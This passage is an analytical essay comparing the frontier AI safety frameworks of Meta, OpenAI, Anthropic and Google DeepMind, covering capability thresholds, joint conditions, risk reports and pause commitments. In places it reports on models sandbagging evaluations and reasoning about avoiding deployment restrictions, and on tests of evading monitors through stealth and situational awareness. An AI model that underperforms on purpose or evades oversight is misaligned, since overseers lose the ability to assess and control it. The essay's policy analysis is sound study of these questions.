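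If cₖ is the model's level in capability k, and sⱼₖ is the level that scenario j requires, a model goes on to the further tests if, for at least one scenario j,

cₖ ≥ sⱼₖ for every enabling capability k in that scenario.

The rule is therefore met when a model has every capability listed for any one scenario, so having several scenarios partly makes up for the strictness of each. A model that has excellent scientific knowledge but explains it badly would not meet the conditions above. It might still meet those of another scenario, in which a well-resourced group of experts scales up production of a dangerous agent, because Meta's only example of an enabling capability there is PhD-level proficiency.

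The results led to one of three risk levels:

| Level | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | The model would not significantly help anyone carry out a threat scenario | Release |
| High | The model would help significantly but would not make any scenario possible | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate |
| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" at least one scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Stop development |

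Meta could rate a model High even if it lacked some enabling capabilities, because Meta only had to find that the model significantly helped with key tasks. But Meta also used the first round of tests to help decide whether to study a model more closely. A low score on one capability might have led Meta to skip the study that would have shown how much the model helped.

To be rated Critical, a model had to "uniquely" enable a scenario, which by Meta's definition means that the scenario would not occur without that particular model. The rating therefore depended on more than the model's own abilities. If two companies have equally dangerous models, an attacker denied one could use the other, so on a literal reading neither model is Critical.

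Meta could also add conditions after a model had met the existing ones. If a model appeared to make a scenario possible, Meta would pause development and look for remaining barriers to the catastrophe. If it found one, it would add a corresponding scenario to the framework and reassess the model, whose rating could then drop to High. This approach made sense if the barrier was real, because an attacker would still fail, but it also let Meta lower a finished model's rating by revising the framework.

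Meta defended its approach as a way to avoid "over-ascribing risk based on the presence of a particular capability alone". Outsiders could not check how well this worked, because Meta kept the full lists of enabling capabilities private and relied on expert deliberation to decide whether a model was strong enough in each.

### Meta's 2026 replacement

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the earlier document on 7 April 2026. It added loss of control as a third area and made the higher levels easier to reach. The main test is now whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, meaning be a material factor in it. A model still reaches Critical if it meets the "uniquely enable" test, and it also does so if its continued development could itself substantially contribute to a scenario.

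Meta gave the consequences milder names, replacing "Stop development" with "Develop with mitigations" and "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations". The practical change may be smaller than the new wording suggests, because the 2025 framework also let Meta proceed once it had reduced the risk enough. Under both versions, Meta can release a High model only after safeguards reduce its risk to moderate.

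Meta also changed how it handles incomplete evidence. Its cyber tests begin with simple hacking challenges, sorted into categories. If the model solves at least 75% of the challenges in any category, with ten attempts at each, Meta runs harder and more realistic tests. Until those are complete, it provisionally rates the model High for the planned deployment and does not go ahead with that deployment.

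A model now goes on to the harder tests if it is strong in just one category, whereas the 2025 framework required all the enabling capabilities. Similarly, a model that meets any one of the initial checkpoints for loss of control goes on to further evaluation.

Meta kept joint conditions for the harder tests. For example, a model can reach High by completing an attack on a realistic corporate network without triggering any alerts. In the tests for loss of control, a model must recognise a monitoring system, bypass it and avoid detection with high consistency. Here Meta also counts the condition as met if it "cannot rule out" with reasonable confidence that the model can evade detection.

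Meta says a model's risk level reflects its "overall risk" before mitigation, based on an "aggregation" of results across scenarios, but gives no formula. A model is rated High if it could substantially contribute to any one scenario, so the worst scenario seems to determine the level, much as the worst category did under OpenAI's 2023 rule.

Fortune (2026) reported on 8 April that Meta had evaluated a new model, Muse Spark, under the updated framework before deploying it. Meta had published that framework the day before, so it presumably did much of the testing before outsiders could read the rules.

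### One model under both companies' rules

Model C is another invented model. It passes all of OpenAI's tests for High cybersecurity and solves 90% of Meta's simple hacking challenges in every category. It has worked alone for 20 hours on some tasks and given up after one hour on others, and its developer thinks there is a 50% chance that it has long-range autonomy. Suppose one of Meta's 2025 scenarios requires both hacking skill and long-range autonomy, and Model C meets the conditions of no other scenario.

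| Rule | If the developer assumes autonomy is absent until shown | If the developer assumes autonomy is present until ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, unconditional reading | Misalignment safeguards required | Misalignment safeguards required |
| OpenAI, joint reading | No such duty | Misalignment safeguards required |
| Meta, 2025 | Training continues under observation | Further tests of the scenario |
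| Meta, 2026 | Provisionally High; no deployment until harder tests are done | Provisionally High; no deployment until harder tests are done |

The test results are the same in both columns. Under OpenAI's joint reading and Meta's 2025 rule, the outcome depends only on what the developer assumes about autonomy. Under the other two rules, strong cyber results alone trigger a duty or a delay.

If the duty is read as unconditional, OpenAI could try to meet it by claiming that Model C lacks autonomy. The mixed results would not support that claim, so OpenAI would need other safeguards, such as monitors that can stop the model.

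Neither assumption uses the developer's estimate of a 50% chance that Model C is autonomous. Suppose, for illustration, that an autonomous Model C would have a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in damage, and that the safeguards would prevent it. The expected damage is 0.5 × 0.001 × $100 billion, or $50 million, so the safeguards are worth having if they cost less than that. A developer that assumes autonomy is absent would put the expected damage at zero. One that assumes it is present would put it at $100 million and might overspend on safeguards. Severe harm is so costly that even a modest chance of autonomy can justify expensive safeguards.

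### When a second condition makes sense

The best argument for joint conditions is that many harms require several capabilities. A criminal could do harm with a model that writes exploits but stops after every step to ask for instructions, and safeguards against misuse address that danger. Such a model is much less likely to escape by itself, so requiring safeguards against escape could slow research without making anyone much safer. Those safeguards can also be expensive, as OpenAI's monitoring of Astra was.

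The main argument against rules that require several capabilities at once is that doubt about one condition can keep the whole safeguard from applying. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI only had to maintain that the model had not demonstrated autonomy, a capability for which OpenAI had no robust test. Nobody had to show that the model was bad at hacking. A company that wants to release a model can contest whichever condition has the weakest evidence.

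A rule that requires several capabilities at once is also easier for a model to evade. Apollo found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on knowledge questions, and in some cases reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. If a model did the same in tests of dangerous capabilities, it could avoid triggering such a rule by hiding just one of the required capabilities, whereas it would have to hide all of them if any one were enough to trigger the rule.

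These problems are smaller when a developer has a sound test for every condition and treats any untested condition as met. Meta's provisional High rating comes close to this for cybersecurity. A developer can also set separate thresholds for misalignment, as Google DeepMind does, so that the duty doesn't depend on a cyber rating.

OpenAI could also have avoided the problem by applying version 2 as written. The misalignment duty would then have applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI could have met it by showing that the model lacked autonomy. This approach would have worked for a model that clearly could not act alone, but OpenAI would have needed a reliable test of autonomy first.

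## Anthropic's change from one safety level to separate findings

Meta's 2025 rules required a model to have several abilities at once. Anthropic's first policy did the reverse, because one dangerous ability was enough to put the whole model on a higher safety level. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers nine versions:

| Version | Effective | Main change |
|---|---|---|
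| 1.0 | September 2023 | One AI Safety Level for each model |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Separate capability thresholds, each with its own safeguards |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | A further CBRN threshold; the threshold for AI research split in two |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Level 3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite, with roadmaps and risk reports |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated research; Anthropic may pause even when no clause requires it |
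| 3.2 | April 2026 | The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand outside review of risk reports |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Automated research threshold excludes cases where overall progress is steady or slowing |

### One level for the whole model

In version 1.0, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A chess program belongs at level 1, because it obviously poses no risk of catastrophe. A level 2 model shows early signs of dangerous capabilities but is not yet reliable enough to add much risk, and Anthropic put its own Claude 2 there. A level 3 model can do "at least one" of two things:

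- substantially increase the risk that someone deliberately causes a catastrophe, compared with what search engines and textbooks already allow;
- show early signs of being able to replicate itself, which Anthropic defined as a 50% success rate on a set of tasks.

Crossing either threshold therefore raised the level of the whole model. One of the policy's footnotes implies a highest-category rule, under which a model's level is the highest that any of its capabilities merits. According to the footnote, people might call a model an "ASL-3 model" if it has capabilities that require level 3 safeguards and none that merit level 4.

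OpenAI's rule of the same year started from four published ratings, whereas Anthropic's level did not show which danger had produced it. Under OpenAI's beta, safeguards could lower a model's rating and so permit its release. A model's ASL instead determined which safeguards Anthropic needed, and those safeguards could not lower the level because it described the model's underlying knowledge and abilities.

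Those safeguards applied together. For a level 3 model, Anthropic had to make its security strong enough that non-state attackers were unlikely to steal the weights. No one could use the model, even inside the company, until experts had spent dozens of hours on each topic trying to get it to help cause a catastrophe, and had failed. The topics had to include both CBRN weapons and cyberattacks.

Suppose a model completes half of the replication tasks but knows little biology. It would still have to take the biology tests, and it would probably pass them easily, since the experts would find little to extract. Anthropic would spend time and money on a danger that the model didn't pose. But if the company had underestimated the model's knowledge of biology, the safeguards would already be in place.

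Anthropic promised to pause training if a model's capabilities were about to exceed what its safeguards could handle. It planned to test models after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) and every three months. Anthropic could lower a model's safety level if society's defences improved, but not because other companies had released something equally dangerous. It would allow a "substantial loosening" of the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe.

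After a year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and admitted several lapses. One round of tests was three days late. Some tests left out basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that the lapses had created no more than minimal risk. The weak tests matter more than the late ones, because if a test underestimates the ability that should have set a model's level, the whole model gets the wrong safeguards.

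### Separate thresholds and two kinds of standard

From October 2024, an ASL described a group of safeguards instead of a model. Anthropic used a capability threshold to decide when to upgrade its protections, and "Required Safeguards" to decide which standard should apply. A Deployment Standard covered how people used a model, and a Security Standard covered how the company protected the weights. A threshold could require an upgrade to either. Anthropic wanted to match safeguards to specific capabilities "rather than broad model categories".

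Anthropic replaced the implicit highest-category rule with separate gates for each category. It also changed what counted as dangerous. Self-replication, one of the two routes to level 3 in 2023, became a "checkpoint" that led to more tests and faster preparation but not an automatic upgrade. Anthropic had concluded that the abilities it originally described did not need level 3 safeguards. It also added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI development.

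Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) retained the company's central promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels".

The separation could not be complete, because anyone who steals a model's weights gets all its abilities. If one threshold requires level 3 security and the others require less, Anthropic must still guard the whole model at level 3. Deployment safeguards can be narrower, since a filter can block questions about pathogens and let questions about software through.

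In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define each level's tests before building models of the level below, explaining that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". This is also a good argument against the 2023 design, which put certain degrees of skill with weapons and at self-replication at the same level of a single scale.

### Level 3 for Claude Opus 4

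Anthropic first activated level 3 in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4, because of the risk from CBRN weapons. It had not established that the model crossed the CBRN-3 threshold, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models, so it applied both level 3 standards as a precaution.

The deployment safeguards were meant only to stop people from using the model for CBRN weapons, and did not restrict most other uses. In the design Anthropic had described the previous October, classifiers screen questions and answers as they appear, slower monitoring checks for anything they missed, and staff respond to newly discovered jailbreaks. Vetted users with a legitimate need can get exemptions. Under the 2023 policy, a level 3 model would also have had to withstand expert attempts to extract help with cyberattacks.

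The security safeguards protected the weights and so applied to the whole model, but Anthropic had designed them around particular dangers. Earlier in May, in version 2.2, it had excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that level 3 security must stop. It argued that the CBRN-3 danger involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft. The danger from automated AI research was mostly that a model would sabotage work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

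That reasoning holds for those two thresholds, but neither describes the danger of someone stealing a model for its hacking skill. A government that wanted that skill might well recruit an employee to steal the model. A safeguard that covers the whole model can still be too weak for a risk that nobody considered when setting the safeguard.

Anthropic treated uncertainty differently for AI research. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, the lower of its two thresholds in this category, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Anthropic published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, rather than treating the threshold as crossed. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to identify the main misalignment risks and explain how it had mitigated them, and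 the report covered some of this.

### Version 3.0 and the duty to pause

Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy. It separated what it planned to do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and wrote that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations alone. The July 2026 version has four thresholds:

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every developer |
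|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons: the model significantly helps people with basic technical training | Keep ASL-3 protections, or better | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons: the model replaces the rare experts a well-funded team would need | Extend equally strong protections to more uses; propose policies to governments | The same argument for well-funded groups |
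| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the level of risk | A strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research and development | Log and analyse all critical AI development; research much stronger security; test alignment and safeguards | Strong arguments covering state-backed users, malicious employees and the AI itself |

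Cyberattacks have no threshold here, though a risk report may still cover them. The 2023 policy named them as a kind of misuse, and they are one of OpenAI's three tracked categories.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals that are not hard commitments. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, one goal was that by January 2027 the company would find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had met this goal, after comparing an automated system with several months of bounty results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported another goal, a policy on how fast AI development should proceed. Readers can check whether Anthropic met a goal, but missing one doesn't block a release.

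Anthropic replaced its old promise to pause with a set of commitments that depend on competitors. In these commitments, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses the automated research threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
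| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

A close race in which at least one competitor is careless fits neither of the situations that require a delay. Anthropic rewrote the policy with this case in mind, and wrote that it had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

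The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one. The wording in version 3.4 is looser, because the duty to delay ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, even if no competitor has released anything.

Both duties to delay also depend on one category, automated research. A model that could help design novel biological weapons but could not automate research would not trigger either duty. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the commitments do not cover.

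### What a risk report must conclude

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months on its released models and some internal ones. For each threat, the policy requires Anthropic to analyse the risk that remains after its safeguards and reach a conclusion. Anthropic must then "provide an overall risk assessment" and explain whether it believes the benefits justify the risks.

Anthropic's requirement for an overall assessment goes further than version 2 of OpenAI's framework, which has no step for total risk. But the requirement is a single sentence that sets no scale or limit and gives no method for combining four findings into one. If Anthropic found each threat low, it could rate the total as low or moderate and follow the policy either way.

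The comparison with benefits has no fixed method either, and the policy doesn't specify what happens if the benefits do not justify the risks.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, approve the report and make the "ultimate determination" about deployment and development. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees.

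Anthropic must follow a stricter procedure if it believes that the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk and justifies going ahead partly because its own models add relatively little to it. The report must then compare the company's models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve the report. OpenAI's marginal-risk clause relies on the same kind of reasoning. Anthropic's procedure does not limit how much risk the company may accept on this basis.

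Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines evidence about a single threat in its section on misalignment, which makes eight claims and then gives an overall assessment of the risk. Two of the claims are that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that expected harm from known misalignment is low. The section also includes Claude's review of this assessment, but the review is weak evidence if the worry is that Claude might deceive people.

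### The findings on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, and its system card reports separate findings for different risks. The model reached the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons but not the one for novel weapons. Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress, so the model did not meet the automated research threshold. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "low".

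Under version 3.4, the chemical and biological finding meant that the model needed ASL-3 protections, which Anthropic already had. The findings on novel weapons and automated research required no further measures, and the policy required Anthropic to report on misalignment. The policy therefore did not prevent release.

However, no written rule connects these findings to the decision. For example, no rule allows release if a model has crossed one threshold and poses a low risk of misalignment, or forbids it if that risk is moderate. Until February 2026, Anthropic's rule was that a model that had crossed a threshold could not be deployed without the required safeguards. The policy now contains plans for each threshold and leaves the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

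The overall assessment may also come at a different time from the release. Anthropic does not publish a risk report with every model. If a new public model is significantly more capable than those Anthropic has already analysed, the company must publish an analysis of that model's relevant risks, but the analysis need not include a new finding on total risk.

The finding on automated research was the least secure. Faster progress meets the threshold for automated research only if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest extended rate it has seen without such help. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

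Doubling here means making two years of normal progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, computing power and better algorithms together bring a ninefold gain in a normal year, so a doubled year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the Opus 5.5 card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Because that figure is a lower bound, it doesn't rule out a doubling.

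METR had access to an unredacted version of the August report and to other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) adds that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from figures in the private report. In Anthropic's example, that speed-up would mean a 76-fold gain in a year instead of an 81-fold gain. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold in July.

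METR's two conclusions are compatible, because a company can cross a capability threshold while the risk of catastrophe is still low.

### A threshold met by expectation

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the automated research threshold. Zinner found the announcement in an amended prospectus for the company's stock market listing. Anthropic based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

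The policy allows both findings because one is about a model and the other is about the company's research as a whole. There is also good reason to let expectations count, because faster progress shows up in benchmarks only after the research that produced it is done. Anthropic had acknowledged to investors that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only after it occurred.

But the two findings make it harder to tell which duties apply. Anthropic must get outside review of a risk report only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it, or if the report is heavily redacted and covers a highly capable model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. If only future models cross it, a heavily redacted report may not yet need review unless the Trust requests it. The commitment for a company in the lead also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop".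 Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, had promised a report on where the company stands against its policy.

### Criticism of version 3.0 and Anthropic's reply

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic had broken promises that people relied on. He thanked the company for admitting in advance that it would not keep them, but thought the change would make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. In a second post on the details, he called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because it relies on flexible arguments and Anthropic can change it at any time. He also relayed the view of Peter Wildeford, another commentator, that if Anthropic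 does not follow the rules it recommends to everyone, at least while it is ahead, its experiment in governing itself has largely failed.

Anthropic's main reply, in the policy's introduction, is that the danger to society depends on every developer. If one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, argues that making specific commitments was a mistake in the first place and that aspirational goals work better.

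The argument is plausible, but it holds only if Anthropic's safeguards remain better than its rivals' and a pause would not persuade any of them to slow down. There is some evidence against the second condition. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic's first policy with leading OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes such frameworks as a foundation for later regulation. Still, publishing a framework is much easier for a rival than stopping work on a model. Every developer can also make the same argument about its rivals, and if they all accept it, none will pause.

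The recommendations also call for a "strong argument" without defining what makes one strong enough. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different views of good risk assessment, and would prefer independent bodies to judge the arguments. Until such bodies exist, each company decides whether to accept its own argument.

Anthropic has since slowed its AI development, although no clause clearly required it to. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that chief executive Dario Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. It also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

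These steps are evidence against the prediction that Anthropic would do nothing that interfered much with its business. They also show how much the company now leaves to its own discretion, since version 3.4 requires neither the 14-day waiting period that Anthropic chose nor the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommended in the same post.

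## Category thresholds at Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and others

Google DeepMind still has a written test of acceptable risk for each of its thresholds, whereas Anthropic now leaves the release decision largely to two of its officers. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. It is the newest of the four versions Google DeepMind lists, the oldest of which is from May 2024.

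### Critical and tracked capability levels

Google DeepMind's framework covers four risk categories, which the company calls domains: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined category for machine-learning research and misalignment. Its main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels. To set one, the company works out the main ways a model could cause severe harm and identifies the "minimal set of capabilities" the model would need to do so. A single level can therefore require several capabilities together, as Meta's threat scenarios do.

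In April 2026, Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is "significant" but not severe. So far only two categories have one.

| Category | Level | What the model can do | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Tracked | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks causing significant harm | None specified |
| CBRN | Critical | Helps the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
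| Cyber | Critical | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation | Critical (exploratory) | Systematically changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Machine-learning research and misalignment | Tracked | Understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that it might seriously undermine human control | None specified |
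| Machine-learning research and misalignment | Critical: acceleration | Has been used to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Level 3 |
| Machine-learning research and misalignment | Critical: automation | Does all the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost | Level 4 |

The security levels come from RAND, a research organisation, and a higher level protects the weights against more capable attackers. Google DeepMind's "2+" adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The company decided against a higher level for cyber risks, partly because automated defences might limit the damage from a theft and because tighter security would slow innovation.

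Google DeepMind's three misuse categories all use the same measure, the expected harm a model adds compared with a world without generative AI. Unlike ratings such as "High", amounts of expected harm can be added together, so these thresholds would suit a limit on total risk. But Google DeepMind can't calculate a total from them because it gives no figure for "severe".

The missing figure also makes the two CBRN levels hard to tell apart, since they differ only in the words "significant" and "severe". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a personal review by a staff member at the research group GovAI, makes this criticism but otherwise welcomes the tracked levels because they prompt the company to act earlier.

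### From early warning to safety case

Google DeepMind assesses a frontier model's dangerous capabilities before first releasing it outside the company. It runs "early warning evaluations", which test the model on specific threats, and tries to give the model the tools and computing power that real users might give it. For automated AI research, it can also use evidence about its own progress, because it doesn't expect anyone else to try much harder than it does to speed up AI research with its models.

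The company sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level so that a model doesn't cross the level unnoticed between assessments. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company examines it more closely and draws up a response plan. The plan usually involves safeguards, but the company can instead raise the alert threshold if it decides that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable.

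Google DeepMind requires a full assessment of a later version of the same model only if that version is meaningfully more capable and the company believes the improvement could undermine its case for accepting the risk. It can also skip the assessment for a small release to trusted testers, provided it would accept the risk even if the model had reached a threshold.

Once a model reaches a level, the company considers security and deployment separately, as Anthropic did from 2024. Deployment measures, such as refusal training, monitoring and user verification, limit what people or the model itself can do with the dangerous capability.

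| Planned step | Misuse level reached | Level for machine-learning research or misalignment reached |
|---|---|---|
| Further development | Adequate security | Adequate security |
| Ordinary internal use | Adequate security | Adequate security |
| High-risk internal use, e.g. automating AI research | Adequate security | Adequate security and deployment measures |
| External release | Adequate security and deployment measures | Adequate security and deployment measures |

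A company worried about terrorists misusing its model has little reason to add filters for its own engineers, whom it has already vetted. It has more reason to restrict internal use if the model itself might cause the harm. OpenAI makes a similar distinction for High models, but it must also halt development at Critical. Google DeepMind's framework has no such requirement, and only the security condition can stop further development.

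A model can meet that condition with the recommended security level or with another level the company judges adequate, for example because it matches what other developers use for similar models. The company can also decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

Google DeepMind requires a safety case before it releases a model that has reached a critical level, and before high-risk internal use if the level concerns automated research. A safety case is an assessable argument that the severe risks linked to the model's critical levels are now acceptable. A model that has reached only a tracked level needs an assessment of residual risk but no safety case, and a model below every level needs neither.

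In misuse cases, Google DeepMind may consider how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, how often people have attempted such misuse, and what other public models can do. If a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind may conclude that its own release adds little risk. OpenAI reasons similarly but promises to acknowledge publicly any change it makes to its safeguards under its marginal-risk clause. Google DeepMind makes no such promise, so outsiders might not learn that a rival's weaker safeguards had affected its decision.

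### Stealth and situational awareness

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0, treated misalignment as a separate, exploratory risk. Version 3.1 has one tracked level for it, which combines three abilities. The model's "instrumental reasoning", meaning its ability to work out steps towards a goal, must give it enough of two others:

- **Situational awareness** is the ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting in which it is running. This would include noticing that it is being tested.
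- **Stealth** is the ability to get around basic oversight.

The combination makes sense because a model that recognises a test would probably still be caught if it can't hide its actions. If it can evade a monitor but doesn't know when it is being monitored, it would have trouble deciding when to act.

OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed that doubt about one required ability can stop a safeguard from applying. Google DeepMind's wording reduces this problem, because a model reaches the level if the company "cannot rule out" that its situational awareness and stealth would let it significantly undermine human control. If tests show strong situational awareness, unclear results on stealth are a reason to treat the level as reached.

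But the company has to decide what would be enough to rule out the danger. In their review, the GovAI staff member calls the definition "notably vague" and points out that readers can't tell which tests would determine this.

Once a model reaches this level, Google DeepMind periodically assesses the risk from misalignment, including from high-risk internal use. It can accept the risk if its safeguards are good enough or if the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. The second condition is harder to establish for a model that can detect when it is being tested, since it might behave well only during tests. If the company finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

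### One model, several thresholds

Google DeepMind's framework does not give a model an overall rating. The company deems a model's risk acceptable for both development and deployment if the model has reached no critical or tracked level, even if it is just below the threshold in every category. Such a model may have reached several alert thresholds. The company prepares a response for each one but has no extra step for a model that has reached more than one.

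For a model that has reached several levels, the rule is only implied. Each level has its own test, and the company will deem the risk acceptable "if" the model passes. Taken literally, a model that has crossed both a cyber level and a research level could pass the cyber test and be acceptable on that basis alone. The company can't sensibly mean this. It also writes that it releases a model only after finding the residual risk acceptable, so the natural reading is that, for every level i,

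the model is below level i, or the residual risk at level i is acceptable.

This rule has the same form as the one in version 2 of OpenAI's framework. A failure in one category blocks the planned release of the whole model, though the company can add safeguards or plan a smaller release and try again.

Google DeepMind considers its deployment measures adequate if, for the levels the model has reached, "the increase in likelihood of harm" from the release is acceptable. Because this refers to several levels but a single increase, it might mean the combined increase across categories. Suppose a release adds 0.8 percentage points to the yearly chance of severe harm through cyberattacks and another 0.8 through biological weapons, and the company would accept one point. The release passes if the company checks each increase separately. If it adds them, the total could be as high as 1.6 points,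 which would fail.

The company probably judges each risk separately. Elsewhere, it describes its safeguards as those needed to make the risk acceptable "relative just to the specific" level, and it sets no limit on the total risk. Its passage on warning governments applies when a model has reached even one critical level that poses an unmitigated risk to "overall public safety", where "overall" describes the public's safety rather than a sum of risks.

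| Situation | What the framework provides | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|
| The model has reached no level | Its risk is acceptable | Stated |
| The model has reached one or more levels | A separate test for each level | Implied: the model must pass every test |
| Several risks are each acceptable | No method for adding them and no limit on the total | None |

Security works a little differently because, as at Anthropic, it has to cover the whole model. A model that has reached both the cyber level and the research acceleration level needs security level 3 to meet both recommendations. The framework doesn't state a highest-category rule for security, but in effect it has one. This rule is weaker than OpenAI's 2023 rule because Google DeepMind can accept a lower security level that it judges adequate.

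Google DeepMind also doesn't name the "appropriate governance function" that approves a release, so it is unclear who applies these tests. According to the GovAI staff member's review, the framework doesn't specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. The reviewer also asks the company to explain how it assesses the overall level of risk from its models, and suggests publishing something like Anthropic's risk reports.

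### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. The company found that Argon came close to several thresholds at once, so the model is a good example of how separate findings lead to a release.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate chapters on CBRN, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of control. As Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes the summary, the company could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was "approaching" three thresholds:

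- the critical level for cyberattacks;
- the critical level for CBRN, because of biological information;
- the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness.

The company did not find "significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, although it found that AI was automating some parts of the work.

The word "approaching" leaves some doubt about which requirements applied. A model near a critical level needs a response plan, while one that has reached it needs a safety case before release. Google DeepMind added safeguards in response to the findings.

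Google then released Gemini 4 Argon in stages, starting outside the company with trusted cyber defenders in its Fairwind Program. The Indian Express reported in *What is Gemini 4 Argon* that Google limited access because of the model's advanced cyber capabilities and was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access to models. According to *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* in Hindustan Times, the trusted defenders and Google's internal teams would get Argon "without cyber guardrails".

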